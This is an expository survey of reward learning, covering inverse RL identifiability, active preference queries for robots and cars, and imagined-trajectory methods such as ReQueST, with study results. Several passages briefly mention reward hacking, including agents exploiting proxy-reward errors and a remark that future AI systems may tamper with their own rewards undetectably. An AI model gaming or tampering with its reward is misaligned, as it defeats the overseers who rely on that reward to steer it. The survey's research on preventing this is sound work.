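A reward function is identifiable if enough evidence would single it out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that perfect behaviour in one fixed environment is not enough, however much of it a learner sees. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for the ambiguity. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding ten to all of them doesn't change anyone's behaviour in any environment. The second is that the environment may never present the choice that would tell two reward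 functions apart.

For example, suppose someone in a maze always walks to square x. They may like only x, or they may also like square y, which lies on the way. The learner can test this by moving the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the person then goes to y, they must like y too. As with the flights, the learner finds out about the second-best option by making the best one harder to get.

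Amin and Singh begin with a questioner who can build any environment, even a physically impossible one, from a given set of states. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, the person can stay where they are or jump to the other state, which shows which one they prefer. The preferred states go on to the next round until one is left, which is the best. The same procedure in reverse finds the worst.
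2. In every other state, offer the person a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best.
3. Adjust α by repeated halving until the person is almost indifferent. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the value of the state is then 1 − α.

The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of a thousandth, about 30 environments are needed. This number understates the person's work, because in each environment the learner sees what the person would do from every state. The person makes roughly 12,000 choices in total, all without error, and must value each state just as they would in ordinary life, even though they can jump from any state to any other. Amin and Singh accept that such control over the environment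 is unrealistic.

They then restrict the questioner to a given list of environments. A greedy method picks the environment that will rule out the most reward functions in the worst case, when the behaviour there is as uninformative as possible. They prove that this method comes close to what the best possible strategy can guarantee if the method is allowed more environments by a logarithmic factor. No strategy can reveal more than all the listed environments together.

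In their test, the questioner could change only the walls of a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to a simulated agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's largest error on any square was 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. Learning from only the best single maze they tried left an error of more than 5. In theory, a questioner who could also use impossible environments could determine the rewards completely, but in this test changing the walls was enough to distinguish the squares worth 1 from those worth nothing.

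Sometimes the learner can't choose its environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that faces one task after another, such as a car that knows it should park but not that it shouldn't box in its neighbours. Whenever the agent does worse than the person would have done by more than ε, the person shows it what to do. If the reward function has d unknown weights, the number of these mistakes is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. The car may never learn the whole reward function, because it may never make the mistakes that would reveal the rest. If it faces the same task every day, it can copy the person, so learning the full reward function is useful only to the extent that the car's circumstances will change.

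The same researchers also describe what can't be learned from a fixed environment. If some combination of features has the same value whatever the person does there, their behaviour gives no evidence about its weight. For example, contact with lava is always zero on a map without lava.

### Later versions

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines Mindermann and colleagues' questions with several environments and a cautious planner. The learner collects a batch of environments it has encountered and picks one list of reward functions for the whole batch. The designer then chooses from that list separately for each environment, because a function that does well in one may do badly in another. When Liampas instead asked for one answer for the whole batch, the learner never settled on a reward function.

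On simulated 12 by 12 grids, questions about a single environment brought performance close to the best possible after about 50 answers, but never identified the true reward exactly. With batches of ten environments, one list (ten answers) was enough. Liampas chose questions with a method that takes less computation than the best ones in the earlier work, so the original method might perform better than it did in this comparison. When each new batch introduced features new to the learner, it needed about 40 answers. Cautious planning roughly halved the variance of the agent's reward while the agent was still very unsure, but it also made the agent stay near its starting point and ignore its goal, which is the pot-of-gold problem again. The answers in this study were simulated too.

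*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for environments where the current proxy reward would lead to high regret and asks the designer for a new reward function there. Real designers took part in tests of the method, and robotics experts confirmed that the environments it found were edge cases that led to bad behaviour. This supports the method's choice of environments but doesn't show how accurately people choose between reward functions.

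In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the lava problem. If a second environment allows some difference between trajectories that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, even unlimited feedback in the first cannot rule out every wrong reward function. They also compare kinds of feedback within one environment. Demonstrations of the best behaviour narrowed down the reward function the most when there were only five pieces of feedback, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons between arbitrary trajectories narrowed it down further because they also rank the inferior ones. Mindermann and colleagues saw much the same pattern, with long lists working best for the first question and short ones working best later.

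Larian and colleagues' method first picks environments that complement each other and then picks the feedback within them. They tested it on grids with lava, holding out ten of the 50 maps. The learned reward functions had almost no regret on the held-out maps, while the same number of answers spread evenly over the environments left some regret. Randomly chosen comparisons did poorly on these grids because the two trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava. The method assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward, so a machine that has to find its own questions may do worse.

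Other recent work also treats the proxy as fallible but changes the question. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the environment fixed and chooses the starting point from which a demonstration would be most informative, for instance about mud, water and lava. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that trains an agent on the proxy and asks people to compare its behaviour with a reference agent's. The method then corrects the proxy only where the proxy gave too much reward. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models now often do the trial and error of reward design themselves. A reward function refined this way is still evidence only about the environments in which the model tried it.

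*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) goes furthest towards idealised options. Its method invents pairs of outcomes and asks which one the person would rather have, for example a 20-minute trip for $12 or a 35-minute trip for $5, whether or not any road offers either. Each answer roughly halves the range of weights that fit the answers so far, so the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of features. Shi and Knox take this bound from earlier work on optimisation and do not test the method. They acknowledge that people without expertise may struggle with unfamiliar hypotheticals, and suggest shifting the invented outcomes towards familiar ones. The method also treats every answer as final, so one mistake can permanently rule out the correct weights. Later answers will not expose the mistake, because the method never asks a question whose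 answer could contradict an earlier one.

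## Robots that ask people to compare two movements

Shi and Knox's method can produce a question about a 20-minute, $12 trip that is not possible on any road, because it treats a trip as a pair of numbers. A robot that shows people clips of how it might move has fewer options if the clips obey its dynamics, the physical rules that link its controls to its motion. It can then ask only about combinations of speed, distance and smoothness that some possible movement produces.

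Roboticists began asking people for comparisons partly because demonstrations are unreliable. Few people can guide all seven joints of a robot arm at once. Drivers can demonstrate only how they drive, but *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to take fewer risks than they do.

### Composing two drives

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner that asks people which of two short drives by a simulated car is better. For each question, the learner first chooses a scenario, which fixes where this car and another car start and everything the other car will do. It then composes two drives for the first car within that scenario. Five features describe a drive: how well the car keeps to the road, to its lane, to the speed limit and to the direction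 of the road, and how close it comes to the other car.

The learner picks its questions by a rule called volume removal. After an answer, Bayes' rule shrinks the probability of each candidate reward function according to how poorly it predicted that answer, and the learner then rescales the results to add up to 1. Volume removal measures how far the total fell before the rescaling. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), points out that this fall equals the probability of the answer the person didn't give:

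volume removed by answer A = 1 − P(A) = P(B)

If the learner expects 70% of answers to be A, then A removes 30% of the total and B removes 70%. The rule picks the pair that guarantees the largest removal:

chosen pair = the pair with the highest value of min(P(A), P(B))

The robot therefore looks for questions whose answers it can't predict, ideally ones where both answers are equally likely. Choosing one question at a time is not too wasteful because, leaving aside errors in the computation, three times as many questions are enough to remove 95% of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove.

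To generate a pair of drives, the learner represents its beliefs by a sample of reward functions. The volume removed is then a smooth function of the steering and acceleration in the two drives, so the learner can search by gradient ascent, as Vendrov and colleagues did for products. Their search could end at a camera that nobody makes, but this one adjusts the car's controls directly, so the simulated car could drive any result.

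However, although both drives are physically feasible, the rule does not require either to resemble anything a careful driver would do. If one drive strays out of its lane and the other brushes past the neighbouring car, the pair may divide the candidates very well. Sadigh sees some benefit in such pairs, since they let the learner ask about choices between two bad outcomes, which ordinary driving data hardly ever contain.

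In simulation, the method recovered an ideal user's weights faster than two alternatives. The first searched a fixed list of ready-made pairs. The second picked a scenario at random and showed two drives, each optimal under some plausible reward function. Those drives presumably looked more sensible, but the pairs weren't selected to be informative, so the result doesn't show that strange drives are better in themselves.

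A further test, more relevant to the choice between idealised and feasible options, let the learners ask about differences in features without having to find drives that produced them. The learners did better overall, and composing questions no longer had an advantage over searching a list. Having to obey the dynamics therefore made good questions harder to find. But the simulated user could judge feature differences alone as easily as a drive, and a real person might find them harder to judge.

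Sadigh also tried the method on people, who each answered ten questions to adjust a common set of starting weights. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered versions of them. However, most of them had very similar learned weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can detect individual tastes. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the limited features and the simulator.

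### Two identical clips

Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in volume removal. If the learner shows the same clip twice, people will choose each copy half the time, whatever their reward function. Because the predicted split is even, no other question can score higher, but the answer teaches the learner nothing. It halves the probability of every candidate reward function, and rescaling then restores the original probabilities. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the computer search tended to get stuck on some other pair before it found a pair of identical clips.

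Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the owner of the plate-clearing robot is equally likely to care only about speed or only about staying clear of obstacles. If the two movements differ in what the owner cares about, the owner picks the better one 95% of the time, and otherwise picks either one with equal probability. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts the 95% figure for a gap of 3.

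| Question | Speed-lover picks first clip | Cautious owner picks first clip | Guaranteed volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Fast and close to obstacles, or slow and well clear | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |
| Fast or slow, both well clear | 95% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.21 bits |

In the first two rows, the learner has no idea which clip the owner will pick, an uncertainty of 1 bit. With identical clips, the owner is just as uncertain, so the question is expected to teach the learner 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the second row, the owner is nearly certain, with an uncertainty of 0.28 bits, which leaves 0.72. In the last row, the learner expects the first clip 73% of the time, an uncertainty of 0.85 bits, and the two kinds of owner have an average uncertainty of 0.64, which leaves 0.21. Volume removal gives the identical clips the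 same score as the best question here, and a much higher score than the last question, even though only the last two questions teach the learner anything.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the information gain and volume removal rules on four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing objects into baskets and reaching past obstacles. Learning was faster with information gain on all four. Simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers to its questions, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. Letting users answer "About Equal" reduced the errors under both rules, but information gain still did better.

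Real people also found the questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 watched a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also more often couldn't tell volume removal's options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain. Bıyık and colleagues didn't compare the learned behaviour on the Fetch because computing it would have taken too long, so the evidence from the physical robot covers only how easy the questions were.

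The learner estimates how sure people will be from the gap in reward, so it counts a comparison as "easy" whenever one clip is much better overall. People may still struggle to weigh the differences if the clips vary in height, speed, angle and distance all at once. Bıyık and colleagues partly address this by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain, with a smaller penalty when one feature differs much more than the rest. The learner stops asking questions when the penalty exceeds the information gain for even the best one.

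### What the question tells the person

A question also gives people an impression of what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues imagine a robot that puts away dishes. It already knows where to stack them but not how high above the table to carry them. It might ask its owner to compare a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and never stacks them. The robot is asking about height, but the owner sees it apparently considering not stacking the dishes at all, and concludes that it hasn't learned that part yet. (The question is informative only if height matters enough to compete with stacking. Otherwise the owner would pick the first movement whatever height they liked.)

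Habibian and colleagues model the owner's inference as follows. The owner notices the average of each feature across the two movements and how much it varies between them. If both movements stack the dishes, the robot presumably knows about stacking, and if they differ in height, it presumably doesn't know about height. Formally,

P(question, if the robot has learned z) ∝ exp(−distance²)

where z lists the features of the behaviour the robot would now choose and its uncertainty about each one, and the distance is between that list and the averages and spreads in the question. A revealing question is one that makes the owner as confident as possible of the true z.

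Asking only revealing questions would be a mistake. The robot might show one movement that starts low and ends high and another that does the reverse. The owner would correctly see that it was unsure about height, but the two movements have the same average height, so the answer would teach it nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore add the two aims together:

score = information gain + λ × (the owner's probability for what the robot has really learned)

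The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to revealing what it has learned when it chooses a question. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions gradually come to serve that purpose instead.

In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of revealing questions and correctly judged which preferences the robot knew. In simulations, purely informative questions revealed no more about the robot's progress than random ones did, while questions chosen with the combined score did well at both informing the robot and showing its progress. But the simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the model assumes, so the tests with a real Fetch arm are better evidence.

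Ten people taught the arm three tasks, answering eight questions from each method per task. They found the combined questions easier and more revealing than the purely informative ones. They didn't rate the learned behaviour significantly differently, although a study of ten people could miss a moderate loss. Ten others then took part in two tests of whether the impression they formed was useful:

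- In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 combined questions, people recognised that it hadn't learned this but had learned the rest. After 12 purely informative ones, they were unsure about everything.
- In a stacking task, people could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready. It usually was after two to four questions. With combined questions they stopped after about six, and with purely informative ones they never stopped before the limit of 12.

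Realistic options have a benefit that measures such as information gain leave out. If the options resemble what the robot would actually do, the person comparing them can judge whether to deploy it. A strange option may teach the robot just as much but give the person the wrong idea of how it will behave.

### Telling people what to look at

A robot can also state what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who has demonstrated a task but couldn't attend to everything at once. For example, someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may reliably keep the mug away from the laptop but give little attention to how close it comes to a person. A learner that treats everything in these demonstrations as intentional can become confident that distance to the person doesn't matter, or even that closer is better, and must then use its first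 questions to correct that belief.

The method first sorts the features into three groups. An earlier technique looks at how features vary in the demonstrations to detect those that the teacher neglected. A language model, GPT-5.2, judges which features are irrelevant to the task, voting ten times on each. The learner then builds an informed prior, a corrected set of beliefs to hold before the first question:

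| Feature | Example | Belief about its weight before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | distance to the laptop | what the demonstrations showed |
| Neglected | distance to the person | no information either way |
| Irrelevant | distance to an apple | close to zero |

The learner asks the question that offers the most information gain under these beliefs. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the two movements tend to differ in those, even though no special rule requires it.

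The second part of the method is an explanation. Before the comparisons, the robot names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it. The learner also changes how it interprets the answers. The usual Boltzmann model has one reliability number, β, for the whole choice, but here each feature has its own:

P(choose A) ∝ exp(sum over features of β × weight × amount of that feature in A)

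When the robot gives an explanation, β is zero for every feature it didn't name. The learner therefore assumes that the person ignored those features, and it learns nothing from a pair of movements that doesn't differ in the named ones.

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a utensil past a stove and, in a second scene, a cup of coffee past a laptop. They compared the informed prior with the standard method, which starts from the uncorrected demonstrations. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the informed prior improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding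 misleading evidence about the neglected ones. Sorting mistakes reduced performance at first, because when the method wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected, the learner discarded good evidence and had to ask for it again.

In simulation, when the teacher had neglected one feature, the explanations helped over the first few questions, but then the robot's performance declined. The learner kept getting evidence that the named feature mattered but none about how to balance it against the others, so it gave the feature too much weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

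In the user study, each of the 12 participants tried both an informed and an uninformed prior, with and without explanations. They answered ten questions about each of two neglected features in the coffee scene. The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier and their purpose clearer. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 25 to about 17. Yet participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations.

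The study used simulated clips because it isn't safe for a real arm to make arbitrary movements near people. Merker and colleagues considered having the arm show only safe movements, but they cite research which found that a learner trained only on acceptable behaviour overrates behaviour that people would reject. A robot may therefore need to ask about movements it will never make, such as ones that would spill the coffee.

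### Does directing attention steer the answer?

One participant found it helpful to get a cue about what to focus on. Another "liked balancing" the features without help, and a third wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. These reactions suggest that the question is ambiguous.

Suppose an owner gives distance from people a weight of 1 and distance from the laptop a weight of 2. Clip A takes the mug one unit further from a person, and clip B takes it one unit further from the laptop. Overall, B is better by 1. The robot then asks the owner to focus on distance from people.

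An owner who follows the instruction to ignore the laptop picks A. The learner also ignores the laptop when it interprets the answer, so it correctly infers that the owner likes the mug to stay away from people. An owner who keeps balancing the two features will pick B 73% of the time. Because the learner still ignores the laptop, it wrongly takes a choice of B as evidence that the owner wants the mug closer to people. A learner that gave the instruction but interpreted the answer as an overall verdict would make a different mistake. When an owner followed the instruction and picked A, it would infer that distance from people matters more to the owner than distance from the laptop.

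So the explanation clarifies the answer if the person and the learner agree on what the question leaves out. Otherwise it distorts what the learner infers, even if it doesn't change what the person wants. The user study suggests that most people followed the instruction well enough for the method to work. But the researchers had told them the four goals of the task and scored the results against weights chosen in advance. The study shows that explanations help people apply goals they have been given. It can't show whether repeatedly drawing attention to one feature would make people care more about it when the goals are their own. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pairs of movements with different features named, then asking which movement they prefer overall. The explanations in the study also always named the feature that the demonstrations had actually neglected, but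 a real robot will sometimes name the wrong one.

Another approach is to let the person say what mattered. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added questions about features to the usual comparisons. In a laboratory study of driving style, the learned reward came significantly closer to what people wanted than it did with comparisons alone. The method still suggests a list of features to the person, but doesn't tell them in advance which one to attend to.

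The robot could also show two movements that differ only in the feature it is asking about, so that the person comparing them has no other differences to ignore. But real movements rarely differ in just one way, since an arm that swings away from a person usually swings towards something else. Merker and colleagues met a similar limit when they planned movements for an arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. Few of the available movements stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so few comparisons could have taught the robot to balance the two. In such cases, an idealised clip of a movement no arm could perform might isolate the feature better than any feasible one.

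### Learning only what changes behaviour

These methods all try to determine the weights, but a robot may not need to know them exactly. Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that a learner only needs to distinguish between reward functions that lead to different behaviour. A question that distinguishes between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour wastes the person's time.

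Suppose a robot arm can pass a laptop by three routes. The first passes 10 centimetres away. The second passes 30 centimetres away and takes one second longer than the first, and the third passes 50 centimetres away and takes four seconds longer than the first. The owner would accept a delay of w seconds for each extra 10 centimetres. The first route is best if w is below 0.5, the second if w is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the third if w is above 1.5. Once the learner has narrowed w to between 0.6 and 1.4, the second route is best whatever the exact value. A learner that chooses questions by information gain would still favour asking whether w is above or below 1, and might invent an odd pair of movements to do so.

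If passing this laptop were the only decision, a robot using value of information would stop asking questions at the same point. Learning up to behavioural equivalence is useful when the robot will face a range of tasks, because the designer can count two reward functions as different if they lead to different behaviour in any of them. Asking fewer questions this way depends on choosing the right range of tasks. In another kitchen, the arm might have to choose between passing 10 centimetres away and passing 20 centimetres away with a delay of one second. That choice depends on whether w is above or below 1, a question that seemed pointless in the first kitchen.

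## Asking about imagined behaviour, realistic or not

A robot that will later work in a second kitchen can benefit from asking about situations that never come up in the first. Sadigh and colleagues' learner could compose new situations because its designers had given it the rules for how the simulated car moved. Outside a simulator, a learner often has to estimate such rules from recordings. It can then imagine behaviour that nobody has recorded, but some of it may be impossible.

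In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested how closely imagined behaviour should stick to what is possible. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), has a setting that controls how realistic its questions are, which they varied to measure the effect.

They explain the appeal of unusual questions with the trolley problem, in which a conductor can divert a train from one track to another. Suppose that in ordinary traffic either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. A conductor who only counts casualties and one who refuses to steer a train towards a person will then always act alike. Their choices differ only if the current track has more people and the other track isn't empty. A learner may wait a long time to observe this, so it is better off describing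 the case and asking.

### Composing a trajectory in a learned world

ReQueST relies on a world model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. A learner can train one on recordings of an agent acting at random. The model also gives each whole trajectory a probability:

p(trajectory) ∝ p(first state) × p(second state, given the first state and action) × …

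A trajectory in which a car jumps across a field gets a very low probability, because no car in the recordings ever did that.

ReQueST generates a trajectory, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the learner turns the networks' average prediction into a reward, for example 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral one and −10 for an unsafe one. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, an agent uses the world model to plan and takes the actions with the highest predicted reward.

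Ideally the learner would choose the trajectory with the highest value of information. It can't calculate that, because it doesn't know the environment in which the agent will later act. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler scores, each written J(trajectory), and compose one trajectory for each:

- **Uncertainty.** J is high where the four networks disagree about the label.
- **High predicted reward.** If the person labels such a trajectory as neutral or unsafe, the learner has found a mistake that the agent would have exploited.
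- **Low predicted reward.** These trajectories supply examples of danger, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.
- **Novelty.** J is high for trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled.

In one task, the early examples showed an agent moving up and to the right until it reached a goal. The networks wrongly extrapolated that going further would be better than neutral. The trajectories with high predicted reward therefore ended in the empty corner beyond the goal. The user labelled them neutral, and the learner corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

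Realism enters through a second term:

query = the trajectory with the highest J(trajectory) + λ × log p(trajectory)

The number λ sets how much usefulness the learner will give up for a more likely trajectory. Here are three possible clips of a car, with made-up numbers:

| Clip | J | log p | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.1 | −2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 |
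| Drifts onto the grass | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Jumps across a field | 0.9 | −20 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −9.1 |

When λ is 0, the learner asks about the impossible jump. At 0.05, it asks about the drift onto the grass. At 0.5, it asks about ordinary driving and learns little from the answer.

Reddy and colleagues also use a setting they label λ = ∞, which works differently from a very large λ. The search can still choose any actions, but the world model determines what follows from them. This rules out the jump but not the drift onto the grass, which a car can do even if few drivers would. The setting therefore limits the search to feasible behaviour, whether or not it is typical.

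### How much realism helped

The best setting was different in each of the three tasks:

| Task | Change between training and use | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Naming handwritten digits | 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in use | in between |
| Navigating a square | start near the goal in training, near a trap in use | 0 |
| Car Racing, a video game | none | ∞ |

In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that asked only about real trajectories from the training environment. An agent that starts beside the goal rarely enters a trap in the opposite corner, so these methods never learned about the trap. When their agents later started near it, none reached the goal, and they had a failure rate of 75%. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap, but it reached the goal in only roughly 60% to 80% of attempts, according to a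 chart in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*.

Unrealistic questions were essential here, but Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to require them. They tried only λ = 0 and λ = ∞, to check that the first would work and the second would fail. Each question showed a single step from the starting corner to a new position. The agent can move at most 0.01 in a step, so no feasible one-step question could have shown the trap. But the agent could cross the square in about 140 steps, so a longer feasible trajectory could have shown it. The result supports asking about places the agent doesn't normally go, but it is weaker evidence on whether the agent has to get there by an impossible jump.

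With the digits, less realistic images worked better up to a point, beyond which they worked worse. The most uncertain images looked like ambiguous but coherent digits, which make good questions. ReQueST's image generator had also learned from all ten digits, while the competing method could ask only about 5 to 9. ReQueST might lack this advantage elsewhere, because a learner can't count on having such a generator for situations that are new to everyone.

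In Car Racing, the agent has to cover new stretches of road and stay off the grass. Unconstrained searches produced clips that made no sense, even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real recorded state and limit how far it could depart from the world model's predictions. With λ at 0, searching for novelty produced clips of the car heading towards the white void at the edge of the map. Fully feasible clips worked best, and the most valuable were those with low predicted reward, which showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could.

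The users in all three tasks were simulated, so the results can't show how often people would misread an unrealistic clip. Reddy and colleagues also tested the digit and navigation learners without any change between training and use. ReQueST then did about as well as the methods that used real trajectories, or worse, because those methods' queries already covered the situations that would come up again. Car Racing had no such change either, but ReQueST did better there because the other methods' queries rarely included serious driving mistakes.

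### Judging a disaster without causing one

The case for asking about imagined behaviour is strongest where real mistakes would be harmful. Leike and Reddy mention a robot that drives into a ditch and an assistant that sends an embarrassing email to its user's boss. If a learner asks only about what an agent has actually done, the robot must drive into the ditch before anyone can label that behaviour unsafe. ReQueST lets a person watch and label an imagined version instead.

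This moves part of the danger to an earlier stage, because an agent that gathers data for the world model by acting at random may end up in a real ditch. Reddy and colleagues reply that one world model can serve many later tasks, so the data need not be gathered again for each one, and that recordings of careful people could replace random exploration. They add that people can judge from the learner's questions when it is ready, as they could with Habibian and colleagues' robot.

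Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with real people. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring a simulated 3D arena containing three apples, and were told not to fall off the edge. A world model trained on their recordings generated short imagined clips. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it came too close to the edge. Drawing the curves took only ten hours in total. The first 500 clips followed random actions, and the search for high or low predicted reward produced another 200. The search could change only the actions, so every clip was feasible according to the world model, as with λ = ∞.

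The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. Depending on the size of the arena, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts, and the contractors committed all of those that happened during training. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall from the data and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe, because the contractors had already marked the area near the edge as bad.

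A second arena contained two red blocks, and a standard agent read its reward from the distance between them. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent learned from the contractors' curves to keep away from the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

Poor image quality caused most of the difficulties. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw zero if they couldn't tell what was happening, but they also drew zero when the agent was looking at a wall. The learner therefore couldn't distinguish unclear footage from footage in which nothing important was happening. Rahtz and colleagues didn't compare feasible clips with impossible ones, so Reddy and colleagues' results on λ still haven't been tested with people.

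The safety argument also depends on people recognising danger in time. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. No slightly unsafe state comes before the drop, so a learner can't mark the approach to danger as bad. They add that future AI systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways that people can't recognise, in which case labels on imagined behaviour won't help.

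A world model's estimate of feasibility is only as accurate as the model. *RENEW* (2026) describes a maze in which the model mistakenly lets the agent pass through walls. People who prefer the trajectory that reaches the goal faster may choose one that goes through a wall, and training on their answers then reinforces the error. A high λ wouldn't prevent this, because the model gives the impossible move a high probability. *RENEW* instead has people judge which trajectory is physically plausible, and uses their answers to correct the world model.

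Another approach has a person produce the imagined behaviour. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object that ReQueST's repeated searches take a lot of computation and keep the user waiting. In their version of Car Racing, someone drives inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and is free to crash. The learner cuts the drives into clips and asks which of two is better and why. The reason affects how much the preference counts. For instance, a preference can count fully if the rejected clip was unsafe, but only three quarters as much if the chosen clip made better progress. In experiments with real users, collecting clips this way took much less computation than the alternatives and sometimes led to better driving. The safety reasons made the agent safer in the respects that people had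 named, but sometimes worsened its performance or made it less safe in other ways.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

In ReQueST, a person answers all the questions before the agent starts work. Many other systems train the agent and the reward model together. The agent practises, a person compares clips of its behaviour, the learner updates the reward model, and the cycle repeats. The learner stores past behaviour and can pick clips from any stage of training. Every clip shows feasible behaviour, since the agent has already done it.

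Researchers had noticed that choosing the most uncertain clips from this store often worked little better than choosing at random. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute this to what they call query-policy misalignment. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it changes as the agent learns. The most uncertain clips often show behaviour that the current policy would hardly ever produce. Answers about them make the reward model more accurate overall, but they don't help the agent with what it is now trying to do.

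They support the explanation with a bound on how badly the agent can misjudge the long-run value of its own behaviour:

average error in value ≤ ε ÷ (1 − γ) + α

ε is the reward model's average error in the situations the current policy visits, α is the error the agent adds when it estimates long-run value from those rewards, and γ sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can grow into a value error of 1. Errors in situations the policy never visits don't affect the bound. The bound covers only how well the agent evaluates its current behaviour, so it doesn't rule out that other behaviour is much better or much worse.

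Their remedy is to choose clips at random from the agent's latest trajectories, usually the last ten. The full method, QPA, also makes the agent practise more on recent experience and gets extra training examples by cutting each clip into shorter pieces. Hu and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE and SURF, two earlier methods that ask about the clips on which several reward models disagree most. A program answered the questions using the true reward:

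| Simulated task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Agent given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |

The scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 300 for QPA on four-legged walking. QPA's lead comes partly from its other two changes, but changing only how PEBBLE chooses clips still improved its results considerably on the tasks where Hu and colleagues tried this. QPA did worse when a fifth or a half of the clips came from the whole store. QPA also beat PEBBLE in a small test with 100 answers from two people.

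Later work has found other reasons a feasible question can be uninformative. *STAIR* (2025) deals with tasks that have several stages, where people tend to prefer clips from later stages. If one clip shows an arm reaching for a door handle and the other shows it pulling the door open, the agent learns little from their answer about how to reach. *STAIR* reports faster learning from comparisons within the same stage. *SENIOR* (2025) also changes how the agent explores, rewarding it for visiting unfamiliar states that people seem to like, so that the store fills with more relevant clips. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs brought only a modest gain over random choice, and the amount of behaviour in each clip mattered more.

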